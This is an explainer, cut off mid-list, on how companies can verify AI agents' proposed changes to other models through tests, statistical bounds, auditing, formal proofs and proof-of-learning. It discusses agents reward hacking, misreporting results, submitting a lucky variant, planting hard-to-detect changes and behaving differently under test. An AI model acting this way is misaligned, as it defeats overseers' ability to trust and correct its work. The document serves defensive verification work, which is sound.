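# Checking the changes that AI systems propose to other models' weights and training

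## How AI systems change other models, and what a check must show

AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by writing and running code, now help build and alter other AI models. An agent may fine-tune a model, write new training data for it or rewrite the program that trains it, then propose the result as a change. Whoever decides whether to accept the change must first determine whether it does what the agent claims and whether it does anything else that matters. The second is usually harder to determine, and much of the difficulty comes from how a model stores what it has learned.

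### Weights, training and checkpoints

A large language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Machine-learning models learn patterns from data, as a glossary from the Belfer Center at Harvard explains, rather than following rules written by programmers. A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, which are arranged in large matrices. The computer turns a text into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another, with simple non-linear steps in between. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. No engineer chose any of them by hand, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight.

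Training sets a model's weights. A program feeds text to the model and measures how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to raise that probability, and moves each one a small step that way. After many repetitions, the model predicts well. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an existing model, using a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of tasks with correct responses. Another common method uses a score, called the reward, instead of a correct response. The model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

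A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A GPT-3 checkpoint takes up 350 gigabytes. To compare a model before and after a change, a checker needs the checkpoints from both points. The checker can then run both on the same prompt, or subtract one from the other to get the weight difference.

### What an agent can propose

The most direct proposal is to edit the weights themselves. The agent computes new values for chosen weights, for instance to replace one stored fact with another, and writes them in without a training run.

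More often, the agent proposes new training data and the training program updates the weights. People can read the data, but they cannot tell from it what model the training will produce, because that depends on how the examples interact with everything the model has already learned.

An agent can also change the training code or the reward, where even a tiny edit can have a large effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The company's model Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag. The crashes made that error obvious, but a flag that changed how the program split or shuffled the data might have slightly changed every resulting model without stopping any jobs. An edit to the reward has an even broader effect because it changes the goal of training.

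Finally, an agent can propose a new architecture, such as one with a different number of layers or different connections between the matrices. The old weights may no longer fit, in which case some or all of the model must be trained from scratch. There may then be no weight difference to inspect, because only matrices of the same shape can be subtracted.

### How much of this work companies hand to AI

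The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes how AI agents and people currently divide research work. Agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives Google's own figure as 75% of new code, all of it subject to review by human developers. The two figures measure different things, and both cover code in general, most of which may have nothing to do with training a model.

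A closer measure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee the agents. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the results. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew some 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Because a Claude model rated Claude's work, there is reason to trust the direction of the trend more than the exact percentage.

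In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were already running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The November figures that Udinmwen (2026) relayed in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* are more modest. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They had a 79% success rate at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. The two announcements are compatible, because the September announcement describes what agents can do under human direction, while the November figures measure how often they succeed alone, which is more useful to someone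 who has to approve their work.

None of these figures counts proposed changes to weights, data or rewards separately. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that public information on the subject is patchy and almost all disclosed voluntarily. It adds that companies often use new models for internal research before releasing them, so a proposed change may come from a model that few outsiders have examined. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* proposes that companies report, among other things, whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

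Anthropic monitors what its agents do. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 a live system screened more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so most pressing to people. Both systems check the agents' actions. Starting a training run is an ordinary action, but the resulting model may still have a fault that nobody wanted, so somebody has to check the model as well. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

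### The two claims

Suppose an agent offers a fine-tuned version of a company's chat model. The agent reports that the new version flatters users less and is otherwise the same.

The first half of that report is the effect claim: the statement of what the change will improve, and by how much. "Flatters less" is too loose to check. A usable version would be that on 1,000 prompts in which a user shows the model a weak piece of writing, the share of answers that overpraise it falls from 40% to 15%. The second half is the preservation claim, that everything else stays the same within a stated margin. If M is the old model and M′ the new one, the two claims look like this:

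- Effect: s(M′) ≤ s(M) − δ, where s is the flattery score and δ the promised reduction.
- Preservation: |m(M′) − m(M)| ≤ ε for every other measure m that matters, where ε is the margin.

A side effect is any change in behaviour that the effect claim doesn't mention. It may be harmless or even welcome. It breaks the preservation claim only if it exceeds the margin on something that matters, so the claim depends mostly on which measures count under "every other measure m that matters".

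Suppose also that the agent used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA leaves the original matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the person or agent in charge chooses. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model is identical to the original when training begins. Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold r × (d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in W. Many users choose a lower rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), for example, uses rank 8.

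A LoRA update with only 0.8% as many numbers as W can still make a large change to W. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can change every one of W's 16.8 million entries. The count doesn't limit the size of those changes either, since doubling every number in B doubles the change to W while the count stays at 131,072. The rank limits the change to 16 directions. For an input x, the output shifts by BAx, which depends on only 16 weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in x. If all 16 sums are exactly zero, the update leaves the output for that input unchanged. But there is no reason to expect ordinary text to produce exact zeros, and a LoRA fine-tune usually adapts many matrices, each of which feeds into later layers.

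Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million numbers in a version of the model RoBERTa that has 125 million, and it averaged 87.2 on a standard set of language-understanding tests, against 86.4 when all the numbers were fine-tuned. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. These results concern tasks that the researchers wanted the models to learn, so they don't measure how often side effects occur. They do show that training very few numbers can change what a model does, and nothing in the method limits it to changes that somebody wanted. Later experiments found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can alter behaviour well outside that subject.

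LoRA does make a checker's job easier in one way, because the company can undo the change by subtracting BA from W′ to recover W. The two thin matrices also take little space. For GPT-3 at rank 4, with only some of the model's matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues saved a 35-megabyte checkpoint instead of a 350-gigabyte one.

### What a checker can inspect

For the flattery fine-tune, the code and data would be a training script and perhaps a few thousand sample conversations. Reading them can reveal obvious mistakes, such as test prompts in the training set or sample answers that were meant to be candid but are curt. It can also reveal gaps. For example, if no conversation involves good writing, the training data doesn't show the model when praise is right.

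Run records are the training logs, including the settings, the random seed that fixed the order of the data, the scores during training, and any intermediate checkpoints. They should also cover the runs that the agent tried and dropped, because if an agent trains twenty variants and reports the one with the best flattery score, that score is partly due to luck. The agent making the claim also keeps these records, so they are only as reliable as the agent.

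The weight difference is exact, so a checker can use it to confirm that the change has rank 16 and touches only the matrices the agent listed, and to measure the size of the change in each one. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will now behave, because the checker cannot interpret those numbers with comparable precision.

The remaining option is to compare behaviour by running both models on the same prompts and comparing their answers. Only this evidence bears directly on what users will experience, but it is limited to the prompts that somebody thought to try.

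The available evidence depends on the proposal. A direct weight edit comes with no training data and almost no run record, but the weight difference captures the whole change. A new architecture may come with plenty of code and logs but have no matching earlier weights to compare against.

### Why a claim may be false

The agent may simply be wrong. Its scoring script may have a bug, the improvement may have come from one lucky random seed, or the result may hold for the small model it tested but not for the large one. For example, agents at Anthropic nearly solved an assigned research problem on small models, but Anthropic says their method did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

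Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the score does improve, but in a way that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure. If the flattery score counts phrases of praise, the fine-tuned model can drop "great question" and still endorse a hopeless business plan. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training favours whatever improves the score. The agent that runs the fine-tuning can also reward hack. If its own training rewarded results that looked good, it may choose the fine-tune that does best on the company's metric, whether or not that reduces flattery.

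Then there is intent, where the agent misstates what the change does in order to get it accepted.

Luck, a hacked score and intentional deception can all lead to the same false sentence in an agent's report. A checker can reject the change without knowing which was the cause, but the cause affects which check will work. Repeating the training with a new seed exposes luck, but a hack will usually survive the repetition because the agent can still exploit the flawed score. To expose the hack, the checker needs a different measure of flattery that the agent never saw. If the agent may have intended to deceive, any evidence that reaches the checker only through the agent's own account is less reliable.

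### Why "nothing more" is harder to show

For an effect claim, the author has specified a behaviour, a type of prompt and a size of improvement, so the checker can write new prompts of that type and measure the improvement. A preservation claim covers whatever the author did not have in mind, so passing tests can never fully establish it, though one bad counterexample is enough to refute it.

The claim that "nothing else changed" is also almost never strictly true, because changing a model's weights shifts its output probabilities at least slightly on nearly every prompt. The claim therefore needs a margin, but a margin can hide a large change on a narrow topic. Suppose the company accepts a one-point drop on a general knowledge test, and 1% of the questions concern drug doses. A model that now gets all of those questions wrong would still pass if its other answers stayed the same.

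Finding no change is also more ambiguous than finding one. A 25-point fall in measured flattery shows the checker that something changed, but an unchanged mathematics score may mean either that the model's mathematical ability is intact or that the test was too short or too easy to detect the damage.

Better measurement cannot settle whether some effects of a change are improvements or damage. A model that flatters less will probably praise less, and some of the praise it withholds will have been deserved. It may stick to its answer more often when a user disagrees, including when the user is right. It may sound colder to someone in distress. The agent could fairly describe some of these effects as the improvement it promised, and a user could fairly call them damage. Somebody at the company has to decide how to classify them, preferably in writing and before anyone has seen the scores.

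## What tests and formal proofs of behaviour can guarantee

A test can show, at a stated level of confidence, that a failure is rare on prompts like those in the test. A formal proof can cover every input in a region, but researchers have so far produced such proofs mainly for small networks, and only for properties they can define exactly.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the company with the flattery fine-tune worries that the new model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. A checker draws n prompts at random from real use, runs the model on each and finds no dangerous answer. If the model fails on a share p of prompts, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker can reject any value of p that would have given a clean result less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which solves

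(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

If a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers a day in a service that answers a million prompts daily. The test would have only about a 1% chance of triggering a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 prompts. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, the checker needs about 300,000 prompts without a failure, and a person or program has to grade every answer.

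Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the exact form of this calculation to a model's repeated answers to one prompt. If harmful answers are very rare, sampling usually finds none, and the checker cannot tell whether the model misbehaves seldom or never. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so their alternative is to have a program search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the chance of harm, however crude the search, so it can refute a claim that the model never misbehaves on that prompt but cannot confirm one.

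In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate to larger numbers of queries from how the highest of these probabilities grows as prompts are added. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. A 300-prompt test could therefore provide evidence about 300,000 queries, but only if the trend continues, whereas the 3/n bound assumes nothing about the model.

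### When the test does not resemble use

The 3/n bound assumes that the checker draws the prompts independently from the same mix that users will send, runs the model with the settings users will get and grades every answer correctly. A thousand prompts made by rewording 50 originals may carry little more information than the 50, for which 3/n is 6%. If the grader overlooks half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles. A model that can distinguish tests from real requests may also answer them differently.

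Test results can depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited the weights of small medical networks to remove 16 flaws. Every edit worked, and 14 of them turned no correct decision into a wrong one in the main test. A further search of about 20 million requests per edit found no broken decisions in 12 cases and one in each of two others. But some edits had written weights as large as 20 million. Even millions of tests at higher precision would not have revealed that every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a lower-precision format that saves memory.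 In that format, one edited network got only 56.6% of its decisions right.

Selection can also invalidate the bound. A variant whose true failure rate is 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 prompts without a failure. If an agent trains twenty such variants and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agent can then submit that one and truthfully report a clean test. To prevent this, the checker can run fresh prompts from a held-out benchmark that the author of the change never sees or optimises for.

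### Ruling out a drop of a given size

Many checks measure a general ability instead of looking for a rare failure. A capability gate, for example, rejects a change if general ability drops measurably. Suppose the gate uses 200 questions, the old model gets 60% right, and a new model is rejected only if its 95% confidence interval lies wholly below the old model's. The standard error of the old model's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, so its interval extends about 7 points either side, from 53% to 67%. The new model's interval is about as wide, so the model can fall from 120 correct answers to 94, a drop of 13 points, and still pass. A gate in one of the trials described later could miss drops in a similar way.

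Comparing intervals is part of the problem. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points, so testing the difference directly would flag an observed drop of about 10 points. The larger problem is that the change passes whenever the checker lacks evidence of harm, so a test with fewer questions makes approval easier.

A margin test reverses the burden of proof. The company decides in advance on the largest drop it will tolerate, say 2 points, and accepts the change only if the evidence rules out anything larger. If d is the observed drop and SE its standard error, the two rules are:

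- No drop detected: d − 1.645 × SE ≤ 0
- No drop larger than the margin: d + 1.645 × SE < 2 points

The factor 1.645 gives one-sided 95% confidence. If both models answer 120 of the 200 questions correctly, the measured difference d is zero, so the change passes the "no drop detected" rule. It fails the margin test because the true drop in accuracy could be as large as 8 points.

The number of questions needed also depends on how often the company is willing to reject a harmless change through bad luck. If a change that makes no difference should have an 80% chance of passing, the formula for a 2-point margin is

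n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / 0.02²

where V is the variance of the difference between the models on a single question. If the models answer separate sets of questions, V is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 and each model needs about 7,400 questions.

The checker needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because a hard question is usually hard for both. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show that when accuracy has not changed, V equals the flip rate, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. They put the flip rate at around 10% for models compressed to run faster. At that rate, the checker needs about 1,550 questions.

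| Comparison | V | Questions to rule out a 2-point drop | Questions to rule out a 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 0.48 | 7,400 per model | 29,700 per model |
| Same questions, 20% flips | 0.20 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| Same questions, 10% flips | 0.10 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| Same questions, 5% flips | 0.05 | 770 | 3,100 |

These figures are for one ability. If the checker must show that a change preserves twenty abilities, and a harmless change has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it will pass all twenty only about 1% of the time. To raise that overall chance to 80%, the checker needs about 3,900 paired questions per ability, or 77,000 in all.

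Kübler and colleagues' test detects drops in accuracy. It counts only the answers that change between right and wrong, and checks whether too many of them became wrong, as one might test a coin for bias. On about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight model. The researchers also found that rerunning an unchanged model with the same command flipped 1.3% of its scores, because of tiny numerical errors.

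Among the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested, one lost an insignificant 0.11 points across six benchmarks, but a separate test of its worst single benchmark flagged it. Running several tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Another model kept almost the same accuracy, at 42.48% against 42.43%, while 8.7% of its scores flipped. Kübler and colleagues count that as no degradation, whereas earlier researchers treated a high flip rate as a warning in itself. Kübler and colleagues are right about accuracy, but a claim that a change preserves a model's behaviour covers more than accuracy, because a model that gains as many correct answers as it loses is still worse for anyone who relied on the lost ones.

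One suggested way to save time is to remove questions whose answers never flip when the original model answers them ten times with a little randomness. This nearly halved a benchmark of 12,032 questions and kept most of the questions whose answers flipped after compression. The method is riskier for a fine-tune, because the damage may fall on questions that the original model always got right, which this method removes.

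### Behavioural shift auditing

The calculations above require the checker to fix the number of questions in advance. A checker who looks at the results every hundred questions and stops as soon as the difference seems significant will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does not require the number to be fixed in advance.

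The checker gives the old model M and the new model M′ the same stream of prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. The checker then chooses a tolerance ε and tests the hypothesis that the distance between the two models' score distributions is no more than ε. The distance is defined using a small neural network, φ, that turns each score into a number. It is the largest gap between the two models' averages of these numbers that any network of this type could produce.

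The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth W of 1. On each prompt, φ, which has trained only on earlier prompts, converts the two models' scores b and b′ into numbers between −½ and ½. The program then updates the wealth:

W_new = W_old × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Next, φ also trains on the new scores, and the program moves to the next prompt. If the models differ, φ learns to exploit the difference and the wealth tends to grow. The program stops and reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. With ε = 0 and a steady gap of 0.1 between φ(b) and φ(b′), the wealth multiplies by 1.1 with each prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts.

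The threshold is 20 because the test limits false alarms to 5%. If the distance is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the checker looks at the results.

A test that ends without an alarm has no matching guarantee. Richter and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect any difference above the tolerance, provided that φ learns well enough, but the proof sets no limit on how many prompts this takes. A checker who stops after 2,000 prompts without an alarm can therefore report only that the test detected no change, not that any difference is within the tolerance.

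The researchers fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights in ways that removed their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same unchanged model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and rewriting questions, also raised average toxicity. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than one deliberately tuned to refuse less. At a strict tolerance, the test caught all five fine-tuned versions in every run, using up to 4,000 prompts. This is good evidence that a few thousand prompts can expose a broad side effect if testers think to score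 for it.

Richter and colleagues choose a tolerance by measuring a difference that the checker already accepts. For translation, they used the shift caused by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. When they then replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23, a much better translator, the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 prompts, because it measures change and a large improvement also triggers it.

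The method needs a program that can score the behaviour, which is hard to write for something like deception. Richter and colleagues also say it is not designed for highly isolated changes, which appear only on rare inputs. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions in their field, no efficient test can find certain changes that someone could plant in a model.

### Proofs over a region of inputs

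Isolated failures can also arise by accident. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) examined edits meant to remove a skill from 160 tiny trained networks, each with four or five input variables. In three cases, the edited network passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but a solver found inputs on which it still had the skill. Two million further random inputs all missed these regions, so by the 3/n bound each occupies at most 1.5 millionths of the input space. Ordinary users would almost never reach such a small region, but someone searching for it might.

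Uddin and colleagues also prove that no fixed, finite set of tests can exclude such a pocket. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps, and three units in a network can produce a narrow spike inside a gap. The proof also covers tests that choose each input based on earlier answers, but not random testing, which still gives the 3/n bound.

A solver avoids the gaps left by testing because it treats the network as a set of equations. The checker enters the opposite of the claim, such as "there is an input in this region on which the skill still works", and the solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists. Units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, make this difficult. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative within the region splits the problem into two cases, so forty of them can create about a trillion combinations.

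Bound propagation takes less computation than exact verification. For a given range of inputs, it calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for every value in the network, layer by layer. It never certifies a false claim, but it can fail to certify a true one because the limits are often too loose. In the simplest version, if two units each lie between 0 and 1, their difference gets limits of −1 and 1, even if the units always have equal values and the true difference is 0.

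Related mathematics can also produce a repair. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) deals with networks that divide a region of inputs into pieces and compute a linear function on each piece. If a linear function respects a linear limit at every corner of a piece, it respects the limit everywhere inside. The algorithm therefore looks for new weights in one layer that satisfy the limits at a finite list of corners, which guarantees that the limits hold for the infinitely many inputs in the region. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds guarantees that the repair is small and local, which are directly relevant to side effects.

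*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends provable repair to two text classifiers built as transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The researchers list inputs that the model must start to classify correctly and others on which its answer must stay the same. A solver finds a small weight change that satisfies a linear approximation of these conditions, and the program repeats the step until the real network satisfies them. The repaired models met the conditions for every input on both lists. The second list provides a guaranteed preservation claim, but only for the inputs on it. Hsu and colleagues also guarantee the model's answer within a small zone around each repaired input, but they measure this zone in the network's internal numbers, so it does not translate into a set of reworded sentences.

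Uddin and colleagues prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another. Their largest model is a transformer with two layers, each 64 numbers wide. The proof of removal covers changes of up to 0.0091 in the numbers that represent the input. Replacing a single token changes those numbers by at least 2.94, more than 300 times as much.

On a transformer only 8 numbers wide, the exact solver could cover every possible input sequence. The skill that the edit was meant to preserve survived, but the largest disturbance it could provably withstand fell from 0.034 to 0.013. An accuracy test on ordinary inputs would have shown no side effect.

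### How large a network the proofs can reach

The largest network entered in the 2026 edition of the annual competition for verification tools was an image classifier with 138 million weights, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-3 has more than 1,200 times as many weights. The problems set for the classifier concern small changes to the pixels of particular pictures.

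Most of the other networks are far smaller. The two vision transformers have around 70,000 weights each, after the team that proposed them cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. In the text entry, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 weights then sorts. The proof covers only the classifier.

Within these limits the tools do well. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. However, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers want tools to eventually output their proofs. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but the running network rounds its calculations. Uddin and colleagues allow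 for this by proving some of their claims with a small margin.

Language models pose a further problem because they have so many possible prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker who can only query the model, and has no compact description of the inputs, may need as many queries as there are inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

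### Why "harmless" resists specification

Even with unlimited computing power, a proof needs a claim that a computer can evaluate. Some useful properties can be stated this way, including the rule that a network should treat similar inputs alike. In a loan application, that might mean that changing the applicant's sex must not change the decision. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that calculates limits on the network's internal values over all inputs similar to a given one, then solves for the smallest change to the final layer that guarantees the network follows the rule.

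Uddin and colleagues worked with skills that a short program can recognise, such as adding two numbers. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising harmless behaviour, and Uddin and colleagues warn that people often disagree about whether a real model's output shows a harmful skill. Nazeri and colleagues cannot list every harmful answer, so they rely on a judge, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their bounds are rigorous only for the judge's verdicts, so they leave out polite but dangerous medical advice if the judge accepts it.

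A preservation claim such as "the new model's outputs differ from the old one's by at most ε" requires no definition of harm. The checker still has to specify which prompts it covers, because the change is also supposed to alter some outputs. For the flattery fine-tune, that means defining the set of all prompts on which the old model would have overpraised somebody.

The size of a change in a model's outputs is also a poor guide to its importance. Uddin and colleagues make this objection to BlockCert, a method that certifies how far an edit moves a model's outputs on a finite set of prompts. An edit can move the outputs a long way without removing the unwanted skill. Small changes can also do damage, as when "mg" becomes "g" in a drug dose, which may alter only one token.

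Narrower proofs may still be useful. The researchers who proposed the competition's text entry suggest using a small verified classifier to screen prompts before they reach a larger model. A company can also specify exactly which computations a training run should perform, which makes it easier to prove things about the training process than about the resulting model's behaviour.

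## Proving that training was carried out as declared

A company can check an agent's account of how it trained a model by fingerprinting the files, repeating some or all of the training, or requiring a cryptographic proof that the agent followed the declared steps. These methods check how the weights were produced, but they do not test how the model behaves.

### Fingerprints of data, code and checkpoints

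A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. If an agent hands over hashes of its training data, script and starting checkpoint before training begins, it cannot swap any of them later without the checker noticing.

A long run can produce thousands of checkpoints, so trainers often combine the checkpoints' hashes in a Merkle tree. A program hashes each checkpoint, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the trainer to every checkpoint. To show that one checkpoint out of 1,024 belongs to the tree, the trainer only needs to reveal that checkpoint and ten hashes.

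Hashes identify files but do not show which data the weights were trained on. An agent could supply a correct hash of 3,000 harmless conversations alongside a correct hash of weights that it trained on something else. To check that the weights came from the declared data, somebody has to repeat at least part of the training.

### Re-running parts of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to prove that training was carried out as declared. The trainer saves checkpoints at intervals, along with the settings and data used between them. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the declared data up to the next, and compares the result with the saved weights. The checker repeats only selected segments because, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, repeating everything would take as much compute as the original run.

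If a share s of the segments is false and the checker picks k at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, the same formula as for random test prompts. By checking 29 segments, the checker has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who faked a tenth of the run. If the trainer used undeclared data in only one segment out of 1,000, the chance falls to about 3%. This matters because, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B*, a few examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

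The formula also holds only if the trainer cannot predict which segments the checker will choose. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer publishes a Merkle root after each pass through the data, and the checker then chooses segments using a random value generated after publication. In tests on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, this procedure wrongly rejected 0% to 4.4% of honest runs. A statistical check of the training records could not detect invented runs that copied genuine statistics, but re-running segments could. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because the checker trained a reference model. Re-running the chosen segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission.

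### Why exact replay fails, and how to fix it

Two honest runs on different machines rarely produce identical weights, so proof-of-learning has to accept weights that only approximately match. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers later found a trainer could produce false records with less effort than honest training takes.

The mismatch comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of 10.02 + 13.162813186645508 + 0.2. Adding from left to right and rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625, but adding the 0.2 before the long number gives 23.375. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel units,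 and different GPU models split them differently. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the differences build up.

Srivastava and colleagues calculate at 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation. This removes most discrepancies between machines, because they begin in the last few digits. Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, since one machine may then round up and the other down, so the trainer records which way it rounded in those cases and the auditor copies it. The method gave exact replay across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of up to 117 million weights. If the auditor's Merkle root still differs from the trainer's, the two can compare hashes down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint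 and the one before it.

Donaghy and colleagues instead force every machine to add in the same order. They also fix the order of the data and calculate each random number from its position in the run, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect the result. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens this way, hashing the state after every step and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. The calculations ran 5 to 7 times slower than in optimised standard software. No single ordinary machine could feasibly replay the whole run, so a complete audit depends on many people each checking some of the steps.

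Newer methods have less overhead. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed for training with 4-bit numbers. A GPU can usually add long lists of these short numbers without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. The program checks when this is true and recalculates the remaining sums exactly. In a 200-step test, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. For larger inputs, the method made each training step take 12% to 60% longer. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor without changing the training software, provided the checker knows which GPU did the original work.

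The company with the flattery fine-tune can avoid most of this effort because it owns the data and the machines. Its checker can rerun the whole fine-tune on the same type of GPU, with the software set to repeat its calculations exactly, and compare a single hash. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% increase in training time for this setting in NVIDIA's Megatron Core software. The company could also run the agent's script itself instead of accepting weights from the agent. It would then have to trust only its own training system.

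Training with a reward is harder to repeat, because one program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two may round numbers differently. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a fine-tune of a 1.7-billion-weight model in which the two programs matched bit for bit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires access to the weights and data, which a company may not want to give an outside auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The prover first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them as a hash would but also hides them. It then rewrites the calculation as a claim that two polynomials are equal. Different polynomials can agree at only a tiny fraction of the possible points, so if the prover's two polynomials agree at a point the checker chose at random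 after the prover committed to them, they are almost certainly equal.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, use such proofs to limit the weight difference. The owner of the original model commits to its weights W₀, and whoever fine-tunes it commits to the new weights W\*. The proof then shows that, for a given matrix, the difference Δ = W\* − W₀ belongs to one of three classes:

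- Low rank: Δ has a rank of at most r, as in a LoRA update.
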